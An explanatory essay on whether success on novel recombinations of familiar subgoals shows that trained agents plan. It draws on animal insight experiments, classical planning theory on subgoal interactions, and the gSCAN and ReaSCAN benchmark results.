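# Novel recombinations of familiar subgoals as tests of planning in trained agents

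## What is the test, and why might it reveal planning?

A recombination test checks what a trained agent does when familiar parts of a task appear in an unfamiliar arrangement. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a program in a simulated maze, or a language model operating a computer. Its tasks divide into subgoals, which are intermediate results such as holding a key. The work of reaching a subgoal is a subtask. Experimenters train the agent on the subgoals separately, or in some combinations, then test it on orders and combinations that never occurred in training. Some researchers take success as a sign that the agent plans, and failure as a sign that it does not. Either conclusion can be right, but the score alone seldom justifies it.

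Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, taught pigeons two separate skills. In some sessions, a bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which the experimenters kept moving around the base of the chamber wall. In others, it learned to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging overhead. The banana was never there while the birds learned to push. Each bird also spent time alone with an out-of-reach banana until it stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana was high up near the edge of the chamber, the box was somewhere else, and there was no green spot.

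Three birds with this full training behaved similarly. Each stretched and turned beneath the banana, looked back and forth between banana and box, and then rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course on the way. Each bird stopped pushing in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, reported that this took roughly one to two minutes. A fourth bird needed 24 minutes, the first 20 of them under bright filming lights that disrupted it.

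Seven more birds had different training. Two had learned to peck the banana but not to climb, and neither reached it. Two could climb and peck but had never pushed the box, and they left it where it was. Another two had pushed the box for long periods without any target. They pushed it around aimlessly, and one happened to stop in a useful place and climbed up after more than 14 minutes. The last bird had both skills, but nobody had trained it out of jumping, so it jumped at the banana for several minutes before solving the problem after about seven minutes. A pass/fail score would not distinguish the lucky bird from the efficient ones.

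Epstein and colleagues explain the efficient solutions without appealing to foresight. At first the banana prompts reaching and the box prompts pushing, and the competition between the two looks like puzzlement. Reaching dies out quickly, because it had never been rewarded when the banana hung that high, and pushing takes over. As the bird pushes, it brings the box under the banana, a sight that has always prompted it to climb and peck. The experimenters call this "automatic chaining". They could not fully explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana. Birds that had never learned to peck the banana did not push towards it, but began to once they had learned, so a history of reward at the banana matters somehow.

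Epstein later gave one bird four separate skills and put the box behind a closed door. The bird solved that too, in just under four minutes, but it twice climbed onto the box when it had moved it only halfway across the chamber, and stretched in vain. These early climbs would be unlikely if the bird had worked out the whole route beforehand, but they could happen if it was responding to a scene that roughly resembled the familiar one.

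### Search, and ways of doing without it

An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations and its goal or instruction into actions. Two policies can produce the same actions through different computations. The agent might use internal search, in which it generates possible courses of action, compares their predicted results and picks one. This requires a world model, which is internal information about what its actions lead to. Or the agent might use reactive chaining, in which it starts each familiar skill when its cue appears and never compares possible sequences in advance.

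*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search, since its designer did the searching. So reliably reaching an outcome, even a useful and complicated one, does not make something an optimizer.

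A computer program can reach goals reliably without planning. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes robot controllers made of an ordered list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. The controller repeatedly checks the list from the top and performs the first action whose condition holds. For a pigeon that must use a box to reach a banana, three rules would be enough: if you are on the box under the banana, peck; otherwise, if the box is under the banana, climb; otherwise, push the box towards the banana. Nilsson shows that, barring errors of sensing or execution, such a program always reaches its goal if every action brings about a condition higher up the list and some condition on the list always holds. It can also recover from mishaps. If somebody kicks the box away, the pushing rule applies again. Whoever wrote the list had to think backwards from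 the goal, but the running program never compares courses of action.

Researchers disagree about whether planning must be defined by mechanism. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) take what they call a behaviourist approach. They measure planning by how well an agent generalises across a vast number of possible layouts, how little data it needs, and how much it gains from extra thinking time. They ask how we should describe a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reply in effect that other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For them, an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Part of this disagreement is about the word "planning", and the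 term "internal search" avoids that part by naming only the mechanism. The rest is substantive, because a policy that chains and a policy that searches will behave differently as soon as a cue is misleading.

### From success to planning

Suppose a task consists of four different subgoals in a set order, chosen from eight. There are then 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possible sequences. If training covers 40 of them, the other 1,640 can serve as held-out combinations, which experimenters keep out of training to use as tests. An agent that succeeds on all 1,640 cannot be replaying whole sequences it has stored.

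Some trained policies seem to rely on stored sequences. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a robot policy that had already learned individual skills and trained it further on a limited set of combinations. The policy then completed 40.0% of those combinations in the right order, compared with 15.0% of combinations that partly overlapped with them and 4.4% of a fully separate set.

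The number of possible sequences does not rule out reactive chaining, in which a cue triggers each skill. An agent with eight skills, each with its own cue, can complete all 1,680 sequences if the right cue appears at each step. The cue may just be the next phrase of the instruction.

There is a positive argument that novelty should favour search, and Hubinger and colleagues give a small mathematical version of it. Let *P* be the total effort of training, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Let *x* be the effort the trained network puts into searching when it runs, *f(x)* the training effort needed to produce a network capable of that much search, and *N* the number of different situations. Training has *P* − *f(x)* left over for tuning ready-made responses and must spread it across all *N* situations, while a network that searches can bring the whole of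 *x* to whichever situation it is in. The best choice is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

If *f* is smooth and rises at an increasing rate, the optimum is the point where one more bit of search would require *N* bits of training. The optimal amount of search therefore increases with variety.

Hubinger and colleagues state that the model assumes every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Recombination tests violate this assumption by design, because their subgoals are all familiar. An agent might need only eight skills and a rule for switching between them to handle 1,680 sequences. The relevant *N* could therefore be closer to eight than to 1,680, and the pressure towards search correspondingly weak.

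A result favours search only to the extent that it is more likely under search than under the rival explanations. In an invented example, a searching agent would pass a test 95% of the time and a chaining agent 90%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing a pass, put the probability of search at about 51%. If the test contains traps that cut the chaining agent's pass rate to 10%, that probability should rise to about 90%. A pass on either version would be strong evidence against memorised whole sequences.

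Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, ran such a test. They first repeated the one-box result, with solutions at 128 and 166 seconds. Then they trained pigeons to push two boxes, one with a flat top and one with protrusions that made standing on it impossible, and put both in the arena with the banana. A bird that understood what the box was for should have ignored the useless one, while a chaining bird should have pushed both, since pushing each had earned it the same rewards. One pigeon moved both boxes but never reached the banana in two tests of roughly ten minutes. Another reached it in all three of its two-box tests but also pushed the useless box each time, in the second test further than the good one. That bird needed 24 seconds to reach the banana when only the flat box was present.

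This favours chaining, but very few birds were tested, and they had practised standing on a third box. They may therefore not have known that the spiky one was unsuitable. An animal that searched a world model with that gap would also have pushed both boxes.

Experiments on crows, by contrast, have produced evidence for planning. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* had suggested that chaining, as in the pigeons, might explain how crows use one tool to fetch another. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, therefore used wooden screens so that a crow at one stage of the task could not see the others. In one version, a crow had to carry a stick to a tube holding a stone, ignore another tube holding a second stick, and then use the stone to release meat from a platform.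 The crow could see no cue at the start showing which way to go. Of 11 crows that were given this version first, four reached 16 correct trials out of 20 with at most five errors.

Gruber and colleagues call the evidence conclusive. It is better than one-box evidence, but the crows got meat for correct trials, so they could have kept learning during the test. This objection is weak for the crow that made no errors in 20 trials, but serious for those that needed 40. Researchers can avoid the problem in artificial agents by using zero-shot tests, which allow no further training on the tested tasks (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

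### Kinds of novelty

A task can be "never seen in training" in several ways. The simplest is a new order of familiar steps. In *HeLM* (2026), a study of robot memory, the robot learns to wipe a window from bottom to middle to top and then has to wipe the same regions in other orders. A task can also pair a familiar action with a familiar object in a new way. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) includes a task of placing a bookmark and then a pen on an open book, although the training data for the robot policies only included pens being placed in a holder or on a ruler. This task involves more than new sequencing, because placing the pen on the book is also a new step.

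Requiring a longer sequence is another kind of test. The robot in *HeLM* practises up to three button presses and must then make, for instance, five. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), a study of language-processing networks, tests the recombining of known parts (systematicity) separately from the handling of greater length (productivity). Kirk and colleagues apply this distinction to agents, using the example of stacking blocks. Putting known blocks in a new configuration tests systematicity, and building taller stacks tests productivity.

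Finally, subgoals can depend on each other in a new way. In Boxworld, one of the puzzles Guez and colleagues use, the agent collects coloured keys from locked boxes, and each key works only once. A trained agent is used to picking up keys and opening boxes, but opening the wrong box can leave it stuck for good, and which box is wrong changes from level to level. Such subgoals interact, meaning that how or when the agent reaches one affects whether it can reach another, or how much effort that takes.

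Only this last kind makes it much harder to succeed by reactive chaining. An agent that follows a list can handle a new order, a new pairing mostly tests whether the agent can apply an action to an object it hasn't been paired with before, and a longer task mostly tests whether the agent can keep track of which step it is on.

### Causes of failure

Failure is at least as hard to read as success. Imagine an agent with the instruction to fetch a key, open the blue door and bring back the ball behind it. It can fail for any of these reasons:

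- Perception: it does not detect the key.
- Grounding, which means connecting words or symbols to the right objects, places and actions: it sees two doors and takes the wrong one for the blue one.
- Skill: it cannot carry out a subtask, or cannot do so from the position in which the previous one left it.
- Skill selection, the choice of which learned skill to run now given the instruction and the progress so far: it heads for the ball while the door is still shut.
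- Memory of progress: it opens the door and then goes back to look for the key.
- Search: the key fits two doors but works once, and the agent spends it on the wrong door because it compared no alternatives, or compared them badly.

Only a failure of the last sort is direct evidence about planning, and an agent that searches well can still fail in all the other ways. Zhang and colleagues told four robot policies which subtask came next and when to switch to it, so the policies had nothing left to plan. The best of the four still completed only 19.7% of the two-step tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this failure to a lack of skill, because training had always started each subtask from a standard position, while in the combined task the second subtask had to start from wherever the first one ended.

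## Which new combinations require looking ahead?

A new combination of subgoals requires looking ahead when the right choice now depends on something that matters only later, and no habit from training happens to give the same choice. Reactive chaining can still handle some new dependences between subgoals. For example, if every door needs its key, an agent can learn "key, then door" as a habit.

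### Taking subgoals one at a time

Richard Korf classified sets of subgoals in 1987. *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) restates his classification, calling subgoals independent if an agent can complete them in any order and serializable if it can complete them in some fixed order. Korf had already defined the second case more exactly in *Macro-Operators* (1985). Subgoals are serializable if there is an order in which the agent never needs to undo one it has reached to reach the rest. If no such order exists, they are nonserializable.

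These differences affect how much an agent has to search. Suppose it has four choices at every step, and each of two subgoals takes six steps. If the subgoals are independent, the agent can solve them separately and must consider at most 2 × 4⁶ = 8,192 sequences. If it must solve them together, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 sequences, about two thousand times as many. Serializable subgoals require about as much search as independent ones if the agent knows the order. If it doesn't, it may have to try both orders, which only doubles the search here, but six subgoals would have 720 possible orders.

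Korf's example of nonserializable subgoals is Rubik's Cube. A natural subgoal is to put one small piece in its place, but all the published solutions move pieces that were already in place to position the others. The number of finished subgoals is also a poor guide to how far away the solution is. Korf calculated the true distance to the solution, which averages 8.76 moves, for all 3,674,160 states of the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and compared it with four simple scores, such as the number of correctly placed pieces. None of the scores picked out states even one move closer than average, and the states that looked nearly finished were further away than average.

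Korf's program solves such a puzzle with macro-operators, which are stored sequences of moves. A macro may disturb finished subgoals along the way, but by its end it has restored them all and achieved one more. The program searches once, while learning, to fill a table with these sequences. After that it solves any scrambled cube without searching, by looking up one sequence per subgoal. Its solutions can be longer than the shortest ones, in the worst case by a factor equal to the number of subgoals. An agent that copes with nonserializable subgoals may therefore have done all its searching during training.

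### The Sussman anomaly

A three-block puzzle named after Gerald Sussman shows how taking subgoals one at a time can go wrong. Sussman's program HACKER stacked blocks by first assuming that the subgoals did not interact, then repairing the plan where they did. In the puzzle, block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It has to build a tower by achieving two subgoals, putting A on B and B on C.

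Suppose the agent begins with "A on B". It moves C to the table and A onto B, which takes two moves. Now it can't move B, because A is on top. It has to put A back on the table, move B onto C, and move A onto B again, for a total of five moves.

Suppose the agent begins with "B on C" instead. Both blocks are free, so this takes one move, but A is now under both C and B. The agent then has to move B to the table, C to the table, B back onto C and A onto B, for a total of five moves again.

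The best plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. It achieves "B on C" before "A on B" and never undoes it, but it uses two moves for "B on C" when one would have been enough. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a tutorial, calls two subgoals trivially serializable if every plan for one of them can be extended to a plan for both without undoing the first. These two subgoals fail this condition, because after the one-move plan for "B on C" the agent has to take B off again to build the full tower.

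Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, distinguish two kinds of ordering between subgoals X and Y. Both depend on what the agent can do in situations where it has just achieved Y and X does not hold. If no plan leads from any of these situations to X, "X before Y" is a forced ordering, because doing Y first ends in a deadlock. If plans exist but all of them destroy Y at least temporarily, the ordering is reasonable but not forced. "B on C" before "A on B" is reasonable in this sense. But the one-move mistake also follows this ordering, so an agent can know the right order and still need to notice that C is in the wrong place.

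Koehler and Hoffmann prove that finding such orderings is as hard as planning itself in the worst case, but they also give a quick test that finds many of them. The test places X before Y if every action that would achieve X without destroying Y requires a condition that can never hold at the same time as Y. In the blocks example, it places "B on C" before "A on B", because putting B on C requires holding B, and the agent cannot hold B while A is on it.

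Korf's even simpler remedy is to add a third subgoal, that the bottom block is on the table. An agent can then build the tower from the bottom up without comparing any plans. Korf concludes that the conflict comes from the choice of subgoals and is not inherent in the blocks. So if an agent has practised "C on the table" as a separate subgoal and has learned to build upwards, the Sussman anomaly no longer tests whether it looks ahead.

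### A battery and a button

Order can also matter when nothing gets undone. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 in a corridor, with a battery at −5 and a button at +3. It can see the whole corridor and must reach both objects. Going to the button first takes 3 steps right and 8 left, or 11 in all. Going to the battery first takes 5 steps left and 8 right, or 13 in all.

A second layout adds a one-way door just before the button, so the agent can get in but not out. Going to the button first now traps the agent, so going to the battery first is the only solution, still at 13 steps. In Koehler and Hoffmann's terms, the ordering is forced. A third layout keeps the door but adds a three-step passage from the button back to the start. Going to the button first works again and takes 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 steps, so it is again the better order.

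Of four agents, three would follow simple habits and one would search. The third agent would leave rooms with one-way doors until last and otherwise go to the nearest object first.

| Agent | Open corridor | One-way door | One-way door and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | Button first, 11 steps | Trapped at the button | Button first, 11 steps |
| Battery first | Battery first, 13 steps | Battery first, 13 steps | Battery first, 13 steps |
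| One-way rooms last | Button first, 11 steps | Battery first, 13 steps | Battery first, 13 steps |
| Search | Button first, 11 steps | Battery first, 13 steps | Button first, 11 steps |

"Battery first" and "one-way rooms last" complete the task in all three layouts, so they have the same pass rate as search and differ from it only by the two extra steps. "Nearest first" fails in one layout, but in the other two it takes the same number of steps as search. An experimenter who tested only the second layout would wrongly conclude that "battery first" looks ahead.

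An agent could still match search on all three layouts, including in step counts, by leaving one-way rooms until last only when they have no exit and otherwise going to the nearest object. Varying the length of the exit exposes this habit. With an exit of *L* steps, going to the button first takes 8 + *L* steps and going to the battery first still takes 13, so the better order changes at *L* = 5. If the exit takes seven steps, the agent with the improved habit goes to the button first and needs 15 steps, while the searching agent fetches the battery first and needs 13.

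One could change the habit again so that the agent goes to the button first if the exit is shorter than the distance from the start to the battery. This rule is exactly right for this family of corridors. With only two subgoals, comparing plans reduces to comparing two numbers, and a network could learn to do that without generating any plans.

Completing one subgoal can also make another easier. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, argued that this kind of interaction deserved more attention than it was getting. In the corridor, suppose the battery lies at −2 and a one-step exit leads from the button to the battery. The battery is now the nearest object, but fetching it first takes 2 + 5 = 7 steps in all, while going to the button first takes 3 + 1 = 4. An agent that has learned to be wary of one-way doors would miss this shortcut, and a test made up only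 of traps would not reveal that.

### What a fixed number of layers can do

Mathematics can partly answer how far habits of this sort can go. Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, analyse policies that take in the current state and the goal and produce the next action in one pass through a neural network. Their results cover relational networks, which accept any number of objects and include transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The relevant measures of a network's size are its depth, which is the number of layers, and its breadth, which is the largest number of objects it relates to one another at once.

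The analysis works backwards from the goal. To clear block B when A is on it, an agent must first clear A, then make sure its hand is free, then lift A off. Clearing A is the same problem one level up, so the rule repeats until it reaches a block with nothing on top. In general, there may be several rules for reaching the same goal, and an agent then normally has to search to decide which action to use, in what order to meet its preconditions, and which objects to involve.

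In some problems, however, a simple check of the current state is enough to decide all of this. Mao and colleagues call such a check a regression rule selector and prove that a network can use it instead of search. If the check takes *D* layers and the rules nest *d* deep, the number of layers the policy needs is proportional to *d* × *D*. For a network that performs the full backward search, the number of layers is proportional to the length of the plan and can be far larger.

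Mao and colleagues apply this to six standard planning problems, each with a single condition as its goal:

- In Gripper, where a robot moves objects between rooms, a fixed breadth and a fixed depth are enough. The robot can go directly from any room to any other, so it never has to find a path.
- In Blocks World, Logistics, Rover and Elevator, a fixed breadth is enough, but the depth has to grow with the number of objects, because the chain of conditions gets longer.
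- In Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes, both have to grow, since no simple rule gives the order in which to move several boxes that block the way.

A fixed-depth network therefore doesn't need search when a simple check picks the next rule and the rules nest to a limited depth. That depth depends partly on how the network represents the world. If the representation includes whether one block is anywhere above another, a single rule finds the top block of a pile of any height. Mao and colleagues point out that a network might learn such shortcuts itself.

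They also trained networks to test the theory. In one task, the agent picks an object of type A, then one of type B, then one of type C. The A must match the B, and the B must match the C. Only one trio fits, so the agent has to take the last pick into account to get the first one right. After training with 10 objects, a one-layer network succeeded in 20% of tasks of that size and in none with 50 objects. A two-layer network succeeded in every test at both sizes. The task plainly requires looking ahead, and two layers are enough for it. It is hard to tell from the score whether those layers carry out internal search. They might evaluate all the candidates in parallel or filter out objects that lack a partner.

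In the second task, networks trained on maps with fewer than 10 cities had to find routes between cities on larger maps. A three-layer network reached the destination every time on 10-city maps, but only 30% of the time with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network that gained layers as the map grew succeeded every time at all three sizes.

In the third task, clearing a chosen block, both kinds of network always succeeded, but with 50 blocks the three-layer network needed 15.7 moves on average and the one with extra layers needed only 3.5. Success alone was very weak evidence of planning, because an agent can always clear the block eventually by moving free blocks onto the table at random.

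Tests of planning should score plan length as well as success. In Logistics, Gripper, Rover and Elevator, an agent with several goals can achieve them one at a time if any solution counts. Mao and colleagues note that this usually stops working if the plan has to be the shortest possible.

Limited resources, such as free space or carrying capacity, are also promising. Mao and colleagues single them out as cases where a small policy network may not exist. A single-use key is also a limited resource. Existing planning benchmarks may be of limited use for testing whether agents avoid dead ends. Koehler and Hoffmann found that most benchmarks available in 2000 contained no forced orderings, so doing things in the wrong order seldom made a problem unsolvable.

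Making the task bigger is a less reliable test. It defeats some shortcuts, but an agent that looks ahead well on small maps can fail on large ones because its network has too few layers to look far enough ahead. Failure on large tasks is therefore weak evidence about what the agent does on small ones. Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly before acting don't have this fixed limit.

### The design rule

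All this leads to one requirement: the test must include cases where chaining predicts a different choice from search.

To meet the requirement, experimenters can start by listing the habits that would have served the agent well in training, such as "nearest first" or the most common order. They then compare each habit's choice with the best choice in every possible test layout, and keep plenty of layouts where the two differ. These layouts must not all favor the same alternative rule. If the more distant subgoal were always the right one to start with, "farthest first" would do as well as search. Pairs of layouts that look almost the same but require different first moves are especially useful. For example, adding an exit to the corridor with a one-way door reverses the direction of the best first move.

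The agent should encounter doors and exits during training, so that it doesn't miss a trap just because they are unfamiliar, as Cook and Fowler's pigeons may have done with the spiky box. But if it trains on a wide mixture of corridors containing both, it may learn the patched habit, and the test will no longer distinguish that habit from search. The arrangements that distinguish the two should therefore be held out of training.

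Recording the agent's first choice also helps. In the corridor, its first step, left or right, usually shows which order it has picked, even if it later mishandles the battery and fails the task.

Whatever layouts are used, the rule can exclude only the habits that somebody thought to write down, and the corridor example showed how easily one can patch a habit after the fact. The best defence is to use varied layouts. With six objects and several exits of different lengths, there are 720 possible orders, and a fixed habit that reliably picked the shortest would have to be much more elaborate than "one-way rooms last".

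## What do the gSCAN results show about combining known parts?

gSCAN, short for "grounded SCAN", is a benchmark for following instructions that combine familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Scores have risen a long way since 2020, and the failures that remained reveal a good deal about which combinations networks find hard. They are poor evidence about planning, because in gSCAN the right actions follow directly from the instruction and the position of the target.

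### From SCAN to gSCAN

The original SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), has no world. A network receives a command such as "jump twice" and must output the matching actions, JUMP JUMP. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, while "and" and "after" join two of them. In one test, the network learns "walk", "walk twice" and so on, but sees "jump" only by itself in training. It must then carry out "jump twice". Each command has one correct output, so there are no alternatives to compare. Standard networks mostly failed such tests at first. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% accuracy on SCAN for a system that must be given a specification of the grammar.

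*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) adds a setting for the commands, a 6 × 6 grid containing an agent and some objects. The network receives each object's colour, shape and size as symbols, along with the agent's position and heading, so it doesn't need to recognise anything in an image. A command consists of a verb (walk to, push or pull), a description of one object and sometimes an adverb, as in "pull the small red circle hesitantly". The agent can walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right.

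The same command can require different actions in different grids. For example, which circle counts as "the small circle" depends on the other circles present. Objects come in four sizes, and the two largest are heavy, so the agent has to push them twice to move them one cell. Adverbs change the whole sequence of actions. To move "hesitantly", the agent pauses after every cell, and to move "cautiously", it looks left and right before crossing each grid line.

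The main training set has 367,933 demonstrations, each pairing a command and a grid with one correct sequence of actions. Scoring is by exact match, so a single wrong action makes the whole answer wrong. The standard network receives the grid once, at the start, and then writes out the full sequence. It never observes the results of its actions, so it is not quite an agent in the usual sense.

The benchmark has nine test sets, called splits. Split A contains ordinary examples, and each of the others contains one kind of novelty. The table gives the scores of two networks, the 2020 baseline by Ruis and colleagues and a transformer that Qiu, Hu and colleagues tested in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021).

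| Split | What is new | Example | Baseline, 2020 | Transformer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing systematic | "Walk to the red circle" | 97.69% | 99.95% |
| B | Calling a yellow square "yellow" | "Push the yellow square", after training on "push the square" | 54.96% | 99.90% |
| C | A red square as the target | "Walk to the red square", after meeting red squares only in the background | 23.51% | 99.25% |
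| D | A target to the south-west | "Walk to the blue square", two cells west and three south | 0% | 0% |
| E | Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | "Walk to the small circle", where the other circle is bigger | 35.02% | 99.02% |
| F | Pushing a square of size 3 | "Push the square", after only pulling squares of that size | 92.52% | 99.98% |
| G | "Cautiously", after one demonstration | "Push the circle cautiously" | 0% | 0% |
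| H | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | "Pull the circle while spinning", after pushing and walking that way | 22.70% | 22.16% |
| I | More than 15 actions, on a 12 × 12 grid | A route of 20 actions | 19.32% at 16 actions | Not tested |

The baseline is a recurrent network, which handles a sequence one item at a time. Its middling scores are partly due to chance. On split E, it reached 53% when the command named the circle's colour, but Ruis and colleagues conclude that it was probably picking at random between the only two circles of that colour on the grid. For split I, they trained a separate copy on sequences of up to 15 actions. It scored 94.98% at those lengths, but 19.32% at 16 actions and 1.71% at 17.

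Qiu and colleagues' transformer uses cross-modal attention, which lets the words affect how the network processes the grid and vice versa. Much of the improvement comes from this two-way link, since removing it lowered the score to 31.42% on split B, 32.39% on C and 43.19% on E. So the transformer got better mainly at grounding new descriptions. This took a lot of training data, and on most splits its scores dropped sharply with less than about 40% of the training set.

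### Where the agent stopped

To find out what went wrong on D, G and H, Qiu and colleagues checked where the agent stopped, regardless of its exact actions. It stopped in the right place in 97.91% of G cases and 88.16% of H cases. In roughly two thirds of H cases, then, it reached the right place by the wrong actions. In one example, the agent went to the correct object and pulled it, but left out some of the spinning.

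This makes it very unlikely that the network failed on G and H mainly because it chose the wrong object. It doesn't show whether the network could have recognised the objects in a camera image, because gSCAN supplies their features directly.

The results on split D are less clear. The agent ended in the target's row in 45.30% of cases, in its column in 32.91%, in neither in 21.78%, and never in both. The network may have located the target but failed to produce the route, but a network that got one of the two distances wrong would produce the same pattern. Ruis and colleagues favour the first explanation because their baseline attended to the correct cell. Qiu and colleagues saw the same in their transformer. This evidence is at most suggestive, because a network can attend to a cell without making proper use of its position.

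### Is there anything to search for?

Suppose the target is two cells west and three cells south of the agent, which faces east. The demonstrations always move horizontally first, then vertically, so the agent turns left twice, walks two cells, turns left again and walks three cells. The same rule works for every target on the grid and requires only the two distances and the agent's heading.

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that in gSCAN generally, once a network has identified the target, it can usually read the route off the grid. The adverbs add a pattern to the route, and pushing adds repeated actions at the end. Nothing the agent does early on closes off an option or makes a later step harder, as going through a one-way door or using up a single-use key would. Reactive chaining and internal search should therefore be equally successful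 on each split.

Exact-match scoring can penalize an agent that searches for the shortest action sequence. In the example above, going south first takes seven actions (two right turns and five steps), while the demonstrated route takes eight. Such an agent would go south first, and its answer would not match the demonstration. Ruis and colleagues state that either order counts as correct on split D, but some later researchers have scored answers against the single demonstrated sequence.

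### Harder descriptions

Even as tests of grounding, some of the splits are easier than they appear. In *ReaSCAN* (2021), Wu, Kreiss and colleagues point out that word order doesn't matter in gSCAN commands, since one could shuffle "walk to the red square cautiously" and still know what to do. Only 62.7% of the cases in split B require both "yellow" and "square" to identify the target. In most of the others, one of the words is enough. When the command names only a shape, as in "walk to the circle", the grid contains just one other object, so a guess is right half the time. When the grid contains more objects, most of them don't affect the answer.

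Wu and colleagues built a harder benchmark, ReaSCAN, to fix these faults. A typical command is to push the red square that is in the same row as a blue circle and in the same column as a green cylinder. The grid also contains decoys, so an agent that ignores one of the conditions or mixes up which colour belongs to which shape is likely to go to the wrong object.

The decoys made the task much harder for the 2020 baseline. On commands with two conditions, it scored 52.77% with them and 89.81% when Wu and colleagues placed the extra objects at random. They also tested the network from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020), which represents the objects as a graph and was the best they knew of on gSCAN. It scored 98.96% on ordinary ReaSCAN examples, but only 42.05% when a red square was the target for the first time, and 22.07% when one condition was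 nested inside another, as in "the circle that is in the same row as a square that is in the same column as a cylinder".

*Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2024) reports that a plain transformer scored 92% on the new red squares and 19% on the nested conditions. The paper's method raised the score on nested conditions to 66%. But when the command had one more condition than in training, the method scored 28% and the plain transformer scored 67%.

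All of this difficulty is in working out which object the command refers to. The action sequences in ReaSCAN have the same spread of lengths as those in gSCAN, and once the agent knows the target, the route is just as easy to plan. A low score on nested conditions is therefore evidence about how a network handles language, and an agent that plans very well could still score low.

### What closed the remaining gaps

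Different methods helped with different splits, and none of them gave the network a way to compare possible routes.

Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022), in *Recursive Decoding*, kept the 2020 baseline's design but had the network choose one action at a time and gave it an updated grid after each action. On sequences longer than those in training, exact matches rose from 2.10% to 84.42%. The original network had usually gone in the right direction and produced the right kind of sequence, but with too few steps. With the updated grid, the network no longer had to keep count of its steps.

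On split D, the same change raised the score only from 0% to 3.11%. Setzler and colleagues noticed that the agent always starts facing east, so going south-west requires a combination of turns that never occurs in training. They gave it random starting headings. If an agent facing west walks, turns left and walks again, it goes south-west, and the same actions take an east-facing agent north-east. With random headings and an updated grid after each action, the network matched the reference sequence in 43.60% of cases. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), the first work to make any progress on D, had reached 11.52% in Qiu and colleagues' comparison.

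Exact match understates this result. On plain walking commands, the agent reached the target in 86.32% of cases, and more than a third of those solutions differed from the reference. In some, the agent took a wrong turn and recovered.

Setzler and colleagues also checked whether more varied training data could explain the gain. Adding random headings alone gave 0.28%. They then trained the original network on all the intermediate grids as well, but still had it write the whole sequence at once. It scored 95.06% on familiar kinds of examples and 0.29% on D.

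Feedback helps because once the agent has walked far enough west, the target lies due south, and the network has seen many targets due south. It only has to choose a sensible next action in a familiar-looking situation. This is very close to reactive chaining. Setzler and colleagues say the network no longer has to "imagine" what happens along the path. So among these studies, the best score on D by a fully trained network came from removing the need to predict. The result also makes it less likely that the baseline struggled on D because it couldn't locate the target, since a network of the same design could walk to targets in the south-west once it got feedback.

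Feedback did not help with the adverbs, with scores of 0% on split G and about 22% on split H. An updated grid contains no information about how to pull while spinning.

Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, made progress there by dividing the work among four separately trained networks and adding 150 invented adverbs, with their own movement patterns, to the training data. One network finds the agent and the target, one produces the route, one decides how to push or pull, and one adjusts the sequence to fit the adverb. On H, the separate networks alone scored 25.87% and the extra adverbs alone 25.27%, but together they reached 76.84%, with a standard deviation of about 27 points between training runs. The score on D stayed at 0%.

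For "cautiously", Ruis and Lake allowed five demonstrations instead of one. The score rose from 1.12% to 80.04%. This time the extra adverbs accounted for most of the gain, since an undivided network trained with them reached 76.26%. One extra adverb was nearly enough. It was almost a mirror image of "cautiously", with the agent looking right and then left instead of left and then right. Ruis and Lake suspect that their networks handle a new adverb by copying the most similar one from their training.

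The one-demonstration version of G is a questionable test of recombination. It is closer to a test of learning a new word, since "cautiously" hardly counts as a known part after one demonstration.

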